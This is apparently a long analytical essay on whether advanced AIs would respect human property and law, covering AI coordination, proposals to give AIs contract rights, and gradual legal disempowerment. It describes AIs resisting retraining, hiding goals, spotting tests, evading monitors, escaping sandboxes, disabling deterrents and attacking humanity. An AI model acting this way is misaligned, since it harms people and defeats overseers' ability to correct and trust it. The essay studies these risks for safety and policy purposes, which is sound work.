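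Language models can already write programs for games of this sort. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had leading models submit programs that could read their opponents' code. Some of these programs cooperated, while others were designed to win as many points as possible or to deceive, so being able to read an opponent's code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

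These methods would not automatically include people. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure for itself if the others did their worst. If the AIs could take everything a woman owns, she can secure nothing, so an agreement that left her with nothing would be as stable as one that let her keep her house. Even if every AI kept its promises, she would be in the same position as Hume's weak creatures.

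### Whether AIs could inspect each other's minds

The programs in these examples are a few lines long, whereas an advanced AI's neural network may have trillions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless expect that AIs could check whether another AI is honest by examining its mind. If that proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check. They think this would be worth a lot of trouble because guaranteed promises would make so many new deals possible.

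Assadi doubts this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like software that anyone can formally verify. He isn't sure that sharing a network's numbers would give AIs any advantage over people, whose brains can also be scanned. Filan thinks it would give them some, because an AI's developers can record all its training data and look at every one of its artificial neurons. Assadi agrees that researchers understand AIs better than they understand human brains.

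Experiments suggest that inspecting a model can sometimes reveal hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

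Anthropic researchers later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. An AI deciding whether to trust another with everything it owned would need a much higher success rate. Newer agents are probably better inspectors, but newer models may also be harder to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models also evaded a monitor more often when the monitor could see only their actions.

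Opacity is less of an obstacle to simulation, because an AI can run another AI's network without understanding it. Assadi told Filan that if he were thinking of starting a business with someone, he would love to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether the person committed fraud. But a simulated AI might notice the test and behave well only during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best models could already tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. An AI's owner could also retrain or replace it after the test, so the AI that signs the deal might not be the one that was tested.

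Even an imperfect ability to inspect other AIs' minds could weaken the law. The secrecy of a large plot depends heavily on how likely each recruit is to talk, so a plotter who could identify most of the likely informers in advance would have a large advantage. But honest AIs could use the same tools, and if they insisted on examining one another every week, they might catch a plotter before it approached anyone. Inspection would therefore help whoever could force others to submit to it, which at first would probably be whoever was already more powerful.

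### Jointly built successors and mergers

Two AIs that couldn't read each other's minds might build a third that they both trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the two AIs overseeing its construction together and letting it act for both, so that neither would have to trust the other. They think people could not take part, because a person could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one.

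Assadi calls such an agent a treaty bot, and considers it the most intriguing of the ways in which AIs might learn to coordinate. He objects that one side could hide a flaw in it during construction, and that a less sophisticated side might be unable to find it. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues gave mathematical support for this concern in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a client who pays a company to train a model, and proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that the company can plant a secret trigger that the client has no practical way to find by testing the model. For some simple kinds of model, the client could not find it even by examining the internals. Two AIs building a treaty bot would be better placed than this client, because each could watch the whole process and insist on doing part of it. The result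 is more worrying for people, who would be in much the same position as the client.

Merging would go a step further, since the two AIs would stop existing separately. Assadi told Filan that this seemed stupid to him, and that nobody averages two models together for any practical purpose. That is too dismissive, since the AI company Cohere built its Command A model in 2025 partly by merging several specialist models. But those specialists came from the same base model and had one owner, and Cohere was combining their skills. A merger of two rivals would also have to reconcile their different goals.

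Rivals would also have to agree on terms. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and they plan to build a successor that makes both. The stronger AI can demand a larger share, so each has reason to exaggerate its strength. Either could prove its strength by letting the other inspect its mind, but this might reveal weaknesses that the other could exploit if the talks broke down. Assadi points out that, in bargaining theory, two obstacles can prevent agreement between fully rational parties: they can't bind themselves to keep a deal, and each knows things the other doesn't. A trustworthy successor would overcome the first obstacle, but the AIs would have to overcome the second before they could build it.

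Assadi concludes that AIs will get better at coordinating but will still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour, which gives them a reason to keep a reputation for respecting property. This is plausible for AIs that have just met. Over decades, though, AIs could keep trying to merge, and each merger would be hard to reverse and would leave fewer independent AIs to defend the law. Hume wrote that if every man were "a second self to another", nobody would bother to mark off one field from the next. Merged AIs would be in that position with one another, but not with human property owners.

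### What Amazon's contracts depend on

Assadi also uses Amazon and the ice cream seller to answer the worry that AIs will coordinate in ways people can't follow. The seller understands owning a cart and selling a cone, and the law protects him at that level. Filan took this to mean that people can take part in any form of cooperation they understand. Assadi agreed, as long as they start out inside the system.

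Filan replied that language and trade had been enormous leaps that left animals behind. Humans were roughly the first species able to build a technological civilisation, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had already discovered every important way of coordinating. Assadi thought this was reasonable but answered that there might not be another leap, and that if there were, people might be able to upgrade themselves enough to make it too. Some useful AIs might also miss it, and they would have reason to fear being robbed next if the others robbed people.

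Amazon also depends on courts more than a society of AIs that can verify one another's promises would. Amazon uses contracts, loans and takeovers better than the ice cream seller does, but these work because a court will enforce them, and the same legal system protects the seller's cart. Amazon would suffer badly if that system collapsed. AIs that could rely on each other's code would have a substitute for the courts, so they would lose much less.

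New York's diamond dealers have long done much of their business without courts. As Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), they settle most of their disputes through their own arbitrators and rely on their reputations. They could probably go on trading with one another if the city's commercial courts closed, but a customer who had bought a fake diamond would have a harder time getting compensation.

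## Giving AIs contract and property rights so that peace pays

AIs that could enforce promises among themselves might still want a court's help in dealing with people. No court would help today, because an AI cannot be a party to a contract. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes a war between humans and AIs more likely. They propose giving capable AIs private-law rights, so that an AI with its own goals could achieve more of them by trading with people than by attacking them.

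### Why threats alone would not deter an AI

A company that owns an AI may delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this even to AIs that are only somewhat misaligned, since an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. An AI that can plan would expect this too, and if it cares about its present goals, retraining is about as bad for it as deletion. A law that punished theft with deletion would therefore do little to deter it, because it would already expect to be deleted or retrained.

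The economist George Stigler made the same point about human criminals, noting that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Courts also can't collect from people who own nothing, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A driver who owns $5,000 and could do $500,000 of damage has too little reason to be careful because he risks only the $5,000, and an AI that cannot own anything has no assets to lose.

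Property would help with both problems. An AI with savings and customers has something to lose besides its existence, so a court could fine it for a small offence or bar it from a market for a larger one. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far the offence helped the AI towards a position where nobody could control it, rather than on the harm done. They would heavily penalise an AI that secretly made itself better at hacking, even if it had hurt nobody yet.

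In a June 2025 interview with Salib, *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan pointed out that a new AI could easily do more damage than it could pay for. He suggested making it buy insurance from the company that built it, which would give the company a reason to build it well. Salib worried that a sole seller could charge the AI almost anything. He suggested denying AIs bankruptcy instead, so they would have to pay their debts from later earnings, though he granted that some weaker models might not earn much.

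But owning property would not make an AI easier to catch. If it thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting caught, the threat of losing $10 million would deter it only from crimes worth less than $10,000, which is probably less than the woman's savings.

### The game without trade

Salib and Goldstein start from a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other side or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means destroying humanity or permanently taking away its power.

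| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. An AI that expects humans to leave it alone gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If it expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. A company that starts the conflict by shutting down an AI keeps most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of the AI fighting back.

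Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that the real situation might be an assurance game from the start. Their model covers AIs that people can't reliably switch off but that can't be sure of winning a war.

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In this version of the game, people can still make AIs work for them nearly all the time, but AIs that obey get 1,500 instead of nothing. That is more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone, so both sides accept this outcome.

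The arrangement is fragile, though. If an unopposed attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would do better to leave the AIs alone, but then the AIs would attack. Everything the AIs get also comes out of the humans' share, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring the right.

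### How small trades could outweigh a war

Contracts are different because they can leave both sides with more. Suppose a buyer and a seller each end up with 3 if both keep a bargain and with 1 if neither does. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so strangers without a court won't trade. A court can make the cheat pay damages, which leaves each of them with 2 after legal costs. Each side now does better by keeping the bargain, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side keeps it too, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side cheats.

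People and AIs could not make themselves safe by signing a contract not to attack each other. If the AIs broke it and won, no independent court would be left to enforce it, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. By contrast, if an AI took payment for a vaccine design and never delivered it, the courts would still exist to enforce the contract.

A trade brings each side only 3, but the two sides can trade again the next day, while they can fight an all-out war only once. After 1,667 trades each side has made 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if contracts were enforceable, humans and AIs would both do best by trading indefinitely.

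Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without changing the law. He guessed that people keep about 80% of the informal promises in his own life. Salib answered that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that it depends partly on law. If an OpenAI model held cryptocurrency today, the company could legally take it, however honest the model had been.

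For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property and to sue, as well as to make contracts. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized everything they owned. Foreigners who had lent those merchants money couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. This also fits Assadi's view that robbing one group frightens other owners. The foreigners had money at stake in the victims' property, even though they didn't expect the Inquisition to target them.

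The calculation of 1,667 trades is flawed because the model gives an attacker 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, as if it had to hand back everything it had earned by trading. A real AI could trade for ten years, keep the proceeds and then attack. At that point, it would compare the gains from attacking only with the gains from future trades.

The flaw matters most in the article's appendix, where the game has only three rounds. Each round of trade brings 4 and a surprise attack brings 10, so a side that trades to the end gets 12. But if it could attack in the third round and keep the 8 it had already earned, it would have 18. The other side would expect this and attack earlier, so trade would never start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation requires a game without a fixed end.

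Even in an endless game, trade beats war only if the players care enough about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but if the players discount the future enough, no number of trades will suffice. Suppose each side values the next trade at a fraction *d* of the present one, the trade after that at *d*², and so on. Endless trade is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.9995, trade overtakes war after about 3,600 trades. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000.

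The more often the two sides trade, the less patient they need to be to prefer peace. With one trade a day, they could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer it, but with one a month, they could discount by only 0.7%. An AI that discounts by 10% a year will keep the peace only if a year's trade is worth at least a tenth of what it could win in a war. A 10% chance each year that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as a 10% discount. Salib told Filan that the model was very simple and that he would like game theorists to build better ones.

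Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite studies which found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today, and that Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. That majority is modest, and there are famous exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which went to war in 1914 even though Britain had been Germany's largest export market the year before.

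The model also treats all humans as one player, and any attack ends trade for good. In practice, an AI that quietly robbed one person could go on trading with everyone else, so the value of peace between humans and AIs would not protect that person. Individuals would have to rely on the fines and lawsuits that become possible once the AI has something to lose.

### How much trust peace requires

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, both sides might attack. Salib and Goldstein point out that their final game is an assurance game, so each side will trade only if it trusts the other to do the same. They argue that trade is still the safer choice because it is risk dominant, meaning that it does better on average when the other side is equally likely to trade or attack.

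An AI that thought humans equally likely to attack or trade would get 3,000 on average by attacking, halfway between 1,000 and 5,000. By trading, it would get the full value of trade half the time and nothing otherwise, so trade is the safer choice only if it is worth more than 6,000. That takes 2,001 trades without discounting, or a *d* above 0.9995. With the smaller numbers in the appendix, where trade is worth 12, both choices average 6, although Salib and Goldstein call trade the only risk-dominant one.

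The amount of trust an AI needs falls quickly as trade becomes more valuable. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI must be 99.9% sure that humans won't attack. At 9,000 it needs to be only 20% sure, and at 14,000 only 10%.

Salib and Goldstein want people to build this trust by granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could take everything a weak AI produced, so letting it keep some would be a sacrifice that showed they meant to cooperate. The state laws against AI personhood signal that people do not mean to cooperate.

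But Salib and Goldstein also reassure people who fear that the rights would be irreversible. They say that if some AIs tried to seize power, humans would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not stop them. An AI that read this passage would have less reason to rely on its rights, because it might lose everything over what other AIs did.

Even without an emergency, voters might want to confiscate a fortune that AIs had built up. Salib and Goldstein reply that this would destroy trade that benefits people. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship generally can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

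### What people could bargain for

Salib and Goldstein use a second model to explain why wars are usually avoidable. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect to get 40% by fighting. Any peaceful split that gave each side more than 40% would be better for both, leaving 20% to bargain over.

The same calculation leaves people with less when the AI is much stronger. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war destroys only 1% of what is at stake, it can expect about 98% from fighting. People could then hope for only about 1% to 2% from a peaceful deal.

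| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | What the AI expects from war | What people could get in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% to 2% |
| 99% | 30% | 69% | 0.7% to 31% |

A deal in the third row would keep the peace, but the woman would probably lose her house. If people still owned most of the world at that point, they would have to hand over nearly all of it. The deal would avoid a fight in the way that a mugging victim can avoid one by handing over his wallet. But if the economy became a hundred times as large, a 2% share of it would be twice what the whole world has now.

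The last row illustrates one of Salib and Goldstein's suggestions. People might set up a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs much more than people, who could get by with older computers. It would barely change each side's chance of winning a war, but it would make winning less attractive to AIs. AIs would have good reason to disable the system before attacking.

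These figures also show why an AI that is gaining power is dangerous even before it is strong. Suppose people have even odds of winning a war against AIs today but expect the AIs' odds to reach 99% in ten years. People can expect to get 40% of the world if they fight now and 1% to 2% if they wait. Unless the AIs can bind themselves not to use their future strength, people may decide to attack at once, and the AIs may try to strike first. International relations scholars call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's rising power.

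Salib and Goldstein say that contract rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides richer, but this works only if people become rich enough. In this example, the world's wealth would have to grow 20 to 40 times before 1% to 2% of it was worth more than 40% of today's wealth. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is more pessimistic than the joint article. He expects sudden shifts in power to be especially likely with AI because its capabilities can jump. He also expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win a war, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. To reduce the danger, he would cap increases in AI capabilities and perhaps let AIs take part in democratic politics.

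Filan argued to Salib that engineers can improve AIs faster than anyone can improve people, so both sides can foresee a day when AIs could take everything, and each may want to fight before then. Salib said Filan should be "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides could predict roughly when trade would stop benefiting them, they would go to war now. Giving AIs contract and property rights keeps the peace only while the end of trade is too uncertain or too distant to affect anyone's plans. Filan asked, half joking, whether people should avoid investigating when trade will end.

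Salib pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead. The example is unfortunate because, although Guatemalans kept their coffee farms, the CIA organised the overthrow of their elected president in 1954, after his land reform had taken unused land from an American fruit company.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while people have something AIs want to buy. At first this could be land, computers or power stations. Once AIs have bought those, the peace depends on human labour. Salib and Goldstein think people may stay better than AIs at some jobs for longer than most expect, because certain kinds of training data are scarce and robots may struggle with delicate work. But they think AIs will probably overtake people at everything eventually.

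Even then an AI might hire people, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. Suppose a robot needs two hours on an advanced chip to work out how to clean a server room, and an hour of chip time is worth $50 to the AI. The AI would pay a person up to $100 to do the job, however slowly, because a person wouldn't use any chip time. If the AI became ten times better at finding primes, an hour might be worth $500 to it, and it would pay up to $1,000. Salib and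 Goldstein therefore say that trade can become more valuable as AIs become more capable.

But AIs would presumably get better at cleaning too. If the robot needed only one minute on the chip, the AI would pay a person at most about $8 to do the job, even if chip time were worth $500 an hour. People's wages would rise only if AIs improved faster at the things they most wanted to do than at the jobs they might hire people for.

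Human wages also depend on what AIs are short of. People need energy as well as food, so an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself than hire them. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then want to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope such an AI might build fusion reactors and run short of chips instead.

Filan objected that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Suppose the cleaning job takes a person all day, the AI pays $8, and a day's food and shelter cost $15. Both sides still gain from the job, provided the person has some other income. People who kept enough farmland could feed themselves and would be no worse off for having the option to trade. The danger is that the AI would find the farmland more useful than the people living on it.

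Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed cost. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people own property, but that helps them only if AIs respect their ownership, and the trade was supposed to secure that respect.

Salib agreed with Filan that a large oversupply of labour could push wages almost to zero, in which case "everybody dies". He also accepted that hiring people might be too much trouble. Filan gave the example of server racks so finely tuned that an AI would find it easier to clean them itself than to explain to a person which parts to leave alone.

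Comparative advantage also gives AIs no reason to pay people whom they can force to work. In the version of the game with a right against deletion, humans can exploit AIs instead of attacking them. Salib and Goldstein never give AIs the option of exploiting humans, but a strong enough AI would have it, as conquerors often did.

Some things people might buy from AIs are hard to check. Filan gave the example of a vaccine that works at first but kills the patient five years later. Salib replied that contract law has ways to handle hidden defects, such as starting the time limit for a lawsuit when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably could have. That would work if the vaccine had gone to only a few people, but if most of the world had taken it, there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. The same could be true if AIs broke a promise not to fight.

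### Rights that AIs should not have

Salib and Goldstein do not claim their proposal would restrain every AI. Their model excludes a single dominant AI that needed nothing from people and could win a war with trivial losses. If the first AIs considered for rights are that strong, "We are dead either way." Goldstein compares such cases to people stepping on anthills, where it makes little sense to ask about strategy.

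They also worry that an AI might use its earnings to become that strong, so they would withhold some rights that people take for granted:

- **Self-improvement.** An AI might improve itself so quickly that it no longer had reason to keep the peace. People who expected this might take back its other rights first.
- **Copying itself.** People take years to raise a child, but an AI can reproduce by copying a file. AIs could soon outnumber people, and copies that worked together might no longer need to trade with them.
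- **Full privacy.** AIs could develop dangerous abilities in secret. War is also more likely when the two sides can't estimate each other's strength.

In exchange for property rights, AIs might have to report how they used their computing power, give regulators copies of their internal settings and stay out of the weapons market. Salib and Goldstein also suggest barring AIs from getting better at some jobs that people still do best. This would preserve the AIs' reason to trade with people, but people would have to keep doing work that AIs could have learned to do.

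Salib suggested to Filan that an AI might agree not to improve itself rapidly if people agreed not to keep building better models to compete with it. Filan noted that giving AIs rights could also slow AI progress. Companies train a model by adjusting it many thousands of times, and a model that became capable enough to have rights might refuse further adjustments to avoid losing its goals. Salib had not thought much about this, but said that such a limit on AI capability might be a good thing.

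Salib and Goldstein argue that, on balance, rights would still reduce the risk from AIs of moderate power, because without rights those AIs would almost certainly attack anyway. At worst, rights would postpone the war. But postponing it could be very harmful if people had a fair chance of winning now and almost none later. The argument also assumes the original prisoner's dilemma. If most misaligned AIs would tolerate having no rights, giving them money and independence could create a new danger.

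### Who would build an AI that could leave

A company that spends billions training an AI expects to own what the AI produces. Filan thought giving AIs property rights might amount to a pause in AI development, because no company would pay to build a worker that could quit on its first day. Salib agreed that a simple version of the law would have this effect, or would drive companies to other countries. He suggested an AI could instead owe its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until the investors had earned a hundred times their money, similar to the cap OpenAI once put on its investors' returns.

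Assadi sees the same problem as an advantage. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to repay them, and he argues that only aligned AIs would. Companies would then have a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem. Salib and Goldstein take the degree of alignment as given and ask how to live with whatever AIs the companies build.

Salib's levy would undermine Assadi's incentive. If the law forces every AI to pay its maker, a misaligned AI pays as much as an aligned one, and the company gains nothing extra by aligning it. If payment is voluntary, the incentive is strong, but it rewards only a narrow kind of alignment. The company needs an AI that wants to send it money, and such an AI might take the woman's house to send more. Companies also already have reasons to want aligned AIs, which are more useful, but they lack a reliable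 way to make them.

Voluntary payment could also weaken the deterrent that Salib and Goldstein want to create. A company would profit most from an AI that willingly handed over all its earnings. That AI would have property rights but no savings for a court to take.

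## How people could lose the law's protection without any law being broken

A homeowner could lose her house even if no AI ever steals, cheats or breaks a contract. A legislature could change the law that protects it, a judge could read the same law differently, or the cost of keeping the house could rise beyond what she can pay. AIs that wanted her land could get it legally by outvoting or outbidding her.

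Many English villagers lost the use of common land in this way. They had long grazed a cow or gathered firewood there. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England and put such land under private control. Landowners dominated Parliament, and few villagers could vote. Villagers who could prove a legal right to the common usually got a plot in exchange, but those who had used it only by custom often got nothing.

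### New voters and new readings of old laws

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which legal changes lead to mass death, though nobody sets out to kill humanity. Politicians first promise to follow the advice of AIs, and the economy improves. Some countries then let AIs hold office, and human voters become a minority. Land becomes worth more for solar panels than for farming, so food runs short. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and most of them starve.

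Giving AIs the vote would be reckless, because an AI can copy itself. In a town of 10,000 human voters, one AI would need only 14 doublings to outnumber them. No country lets AIs vote, and legislators could keep it that way. But the first step in the story requires no new law, since politicians may already take advice from anyone they like, including AIs.

Judges can also change how far an owner's rights protect them without anyone rewriting those rights. The US Constitution lets governments take property only for "public use" and with compensation. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city of New London could take Susette Kelo's house for a private redevelopment, because economic growth counted as a public use. By that reasoning, a city could take a street of houses for a data centre. The decision was so unpopular that more than 40 states tightened their own rules. Homeowners gained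 that protection because they could vote, a remedy that people living under AI legislators might not have.

### Taxes and food prices

Suppose the woman's plot is worth $200,000 and the county taxes it at 1%, or $2,000 a year. AIs then start buying land nearby for data centres, and plots like hers sell for $5 million. Her tax bill rises to $50,000 a year, though the tax rate hasn't changed. If she can't pay, the county can sell the house. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the county must give her whatever the sale raises beyond her debt. She would leave with nearly $5 million, which would make her rich if she could find a home somewhere AIs had not bid up prices.

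A heavier tax would leave her with much less. If an AI could earn $250,000 a year from the plot, the plot would be worth $5 million at 5% interest. A tax that took 90% of those potential earnings from every landowner would cut its price to $500,000, and a 100% tax would cut it to zero. An AI could pay the tax from what the land earned, but the woman only lives there and has no earnings from the land to pay it with.

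The American economist Henry George proposed a tax much like this in 1879 to help the poor. It treats all owners alike, so AIs that held most of their wealth in chips could support it without fearing for their own property. Fear that their property would be taken next might stop AIs from seizing human property outright, but it would do little to stop a general tax.

Prices could do as much damage as taxes. American cropland rented for about $160 an acre in 2024, and solar developers often offer several times that. The higher offers benefit farmers who own land but hurt people who buy food, because food prices have to rise until growing crops pays as well as leasing the land for solar. Barnett argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that AI could also push wages below what it costs to stay alive. If that happened, people would have to live off their property, and the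 poorer half of the world's population owns only about 2% of the world's wealth.

The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people, is a human precedent. The economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less food that year than its recent average, though some historians think the shortage was worse. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice faster than rural wages, and labourers starved because they could not buy it. Sen wrote that such deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance". The labourers had no legal claim to food they could not buy, so they could starve without anyone stealing from them.

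### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Barnett expects people to live off their investments, as retirees do. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Ian Turner objected that this works only if people earn at least as much on their capital as AIs do. If AIs are better investors, Turner asked, won't they end up owning everything?

Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%. After living expenses, human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%.

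| Years from now | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 117 | 91% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 13,781 | 49% |
| 150 | 149,000 | 1.6 million | 8% |
| 200 | 1.7 million | 190 million | 0.9% |

For the first 50 years people would hardly notice. After 200 years they would own less than 1% of the total but be about 17,000 times as rich as they are now. If they spent another 3% of their wealth each year, so that it grew by only 2%, their share would fall to about 5% within a century.

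How well a person could live on a tiny share would depend on what she wanted to buy. AIs could probably make more robots and medicines as demand grew, but they could not make more land on Earth. If the price of land kept pace with total wealth, money that buys a plot the size of a tennis court today would buy one about the size of a double bed after 200 years of growth. People who had never sold their land would avoid this problem, unless a land tax forced them to sell.

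The gap between 5% and 10% is only an assumption. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel draw on Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to big funds' ability to hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. AIs might have a similar advantage over people, but people could hire AI managers. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses an argument that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers, so everyone will earn the same return and today's inequalities will persist unchanged.

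Even with equal returns on their investments, people could lose their share of wealth if they could not invest in everything. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new firms, which outsiders often cannot buy into. Even today nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. The essay's guess is that existing owners usually keep less than half of the value in each round, in which case their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds.

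The essay's main example is the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but within 200 years they had lost their dominance, peacefully in many countries. Barnett used the same example to reassure people in his reply to Kulveit. He argued that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and that nearly everyone else gained.

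British history gives Barnett some support. In 1909 the House of Lords blocked a budget that taxed land, and two years later it lost its power to veto such bills. Estate duty, a tax on inherited wealth introduced in 1894, reached a top rate of 80% by 1949. Even so, the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. But the voters who taxed the aristocrats were also human and needed the same food and air. Few of them would have supported a tax that left aristocrats without enough to eat.

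Barnett also argues on moral grounds that AIs may deserve consideration for their own sake, much as children deserve to grow up and pursue goals their parents don't share. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, also by Barnett, accepts that human influence could become very small and suggests that people could adapt by upgrading their minds or simply enjoying the new wealth. One can accept all this and still ask what would stop AI voters from taxing the woman out of her home.

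### When AIs write, judge and enforce the law

Kolt argues that AI agents will make and enforce law as well as use it and be subject to it. This has already begun. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and some American federal judges use AI to research and draft opinions. AI agents could also look for tax evasion, or watch traffic cameras and issue fines. Kolt expects that they may in time decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

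An AI that helps write the rules may stand to gain from what they say. Kolt gives the example of an agent that loosens cryptocurrency regulations because they hinder its transactions. Human legislators have such conflicts of interest too, and courts can sometimes correct them. Kolt worries, however, that a handful of base models will power most legal agents. If one model drafts a tax law, assesses a taxpayer's bill and decides her appeal, she is in effect appealing to the same system that made the decision.

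The traditional requirements of the rule of law would also be harder to meet. AIs could revise rules so quickly that nobody would know the current law. An AI judge might give reasons that no human could follow. Negligence law might require people to guard against thousands of remote risks, as a careful AI would. Rules might even adjust to each person in real time, and so be neither general nor public. Kolt thinks such rules would be arbitrary power rather than law.

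Some of these problems have a remedy. Most people haven't read their country's tax code, but they can hire someone who has. Similarly, an AI lawyer could explain the new rules to the woman and track them minute by minute, though she would need to be sure it was really working for her. Kolt notes that AIs might also make the law more consistent.

Police today miss most small offences, but AIs might catch every one. Kolt fears that this "perfect enforcement" would crush civil disobedience and would punish people who wanted to challenge a bad law before they could do so in court. It would also be harder on people than on AIs, even if the rules were identical, because an AI need never forget a filing deadline or drift over the speed limit.

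Kolt thinks any plan to restrain AIs with laws that AIs help to write is circular. He warns of "legal disempowerment", in which people gradually lose their influence over the legal system. He also doubts the proposal to give AIs contract and property rights, because companies used legal recognition to gain power and then to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends.

Even if AI lawmakers overcame every problem on Kolt's list and produced stable, public, general rules that impartial AI judges applied to everyone, the woman might still be landless. Joseph Raz, one of the philosophers Kolt relies on, argued in the 1970s that a legal system built on racial segregation and widespread poverty could in principle satisfy the rule of law better than the Western democracies do. The rule of law would protect the woman from a corrupt official or a sudden decree, but not from a land tax that AIs had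 announced ten years in advance.

### Why governments look after their citizens

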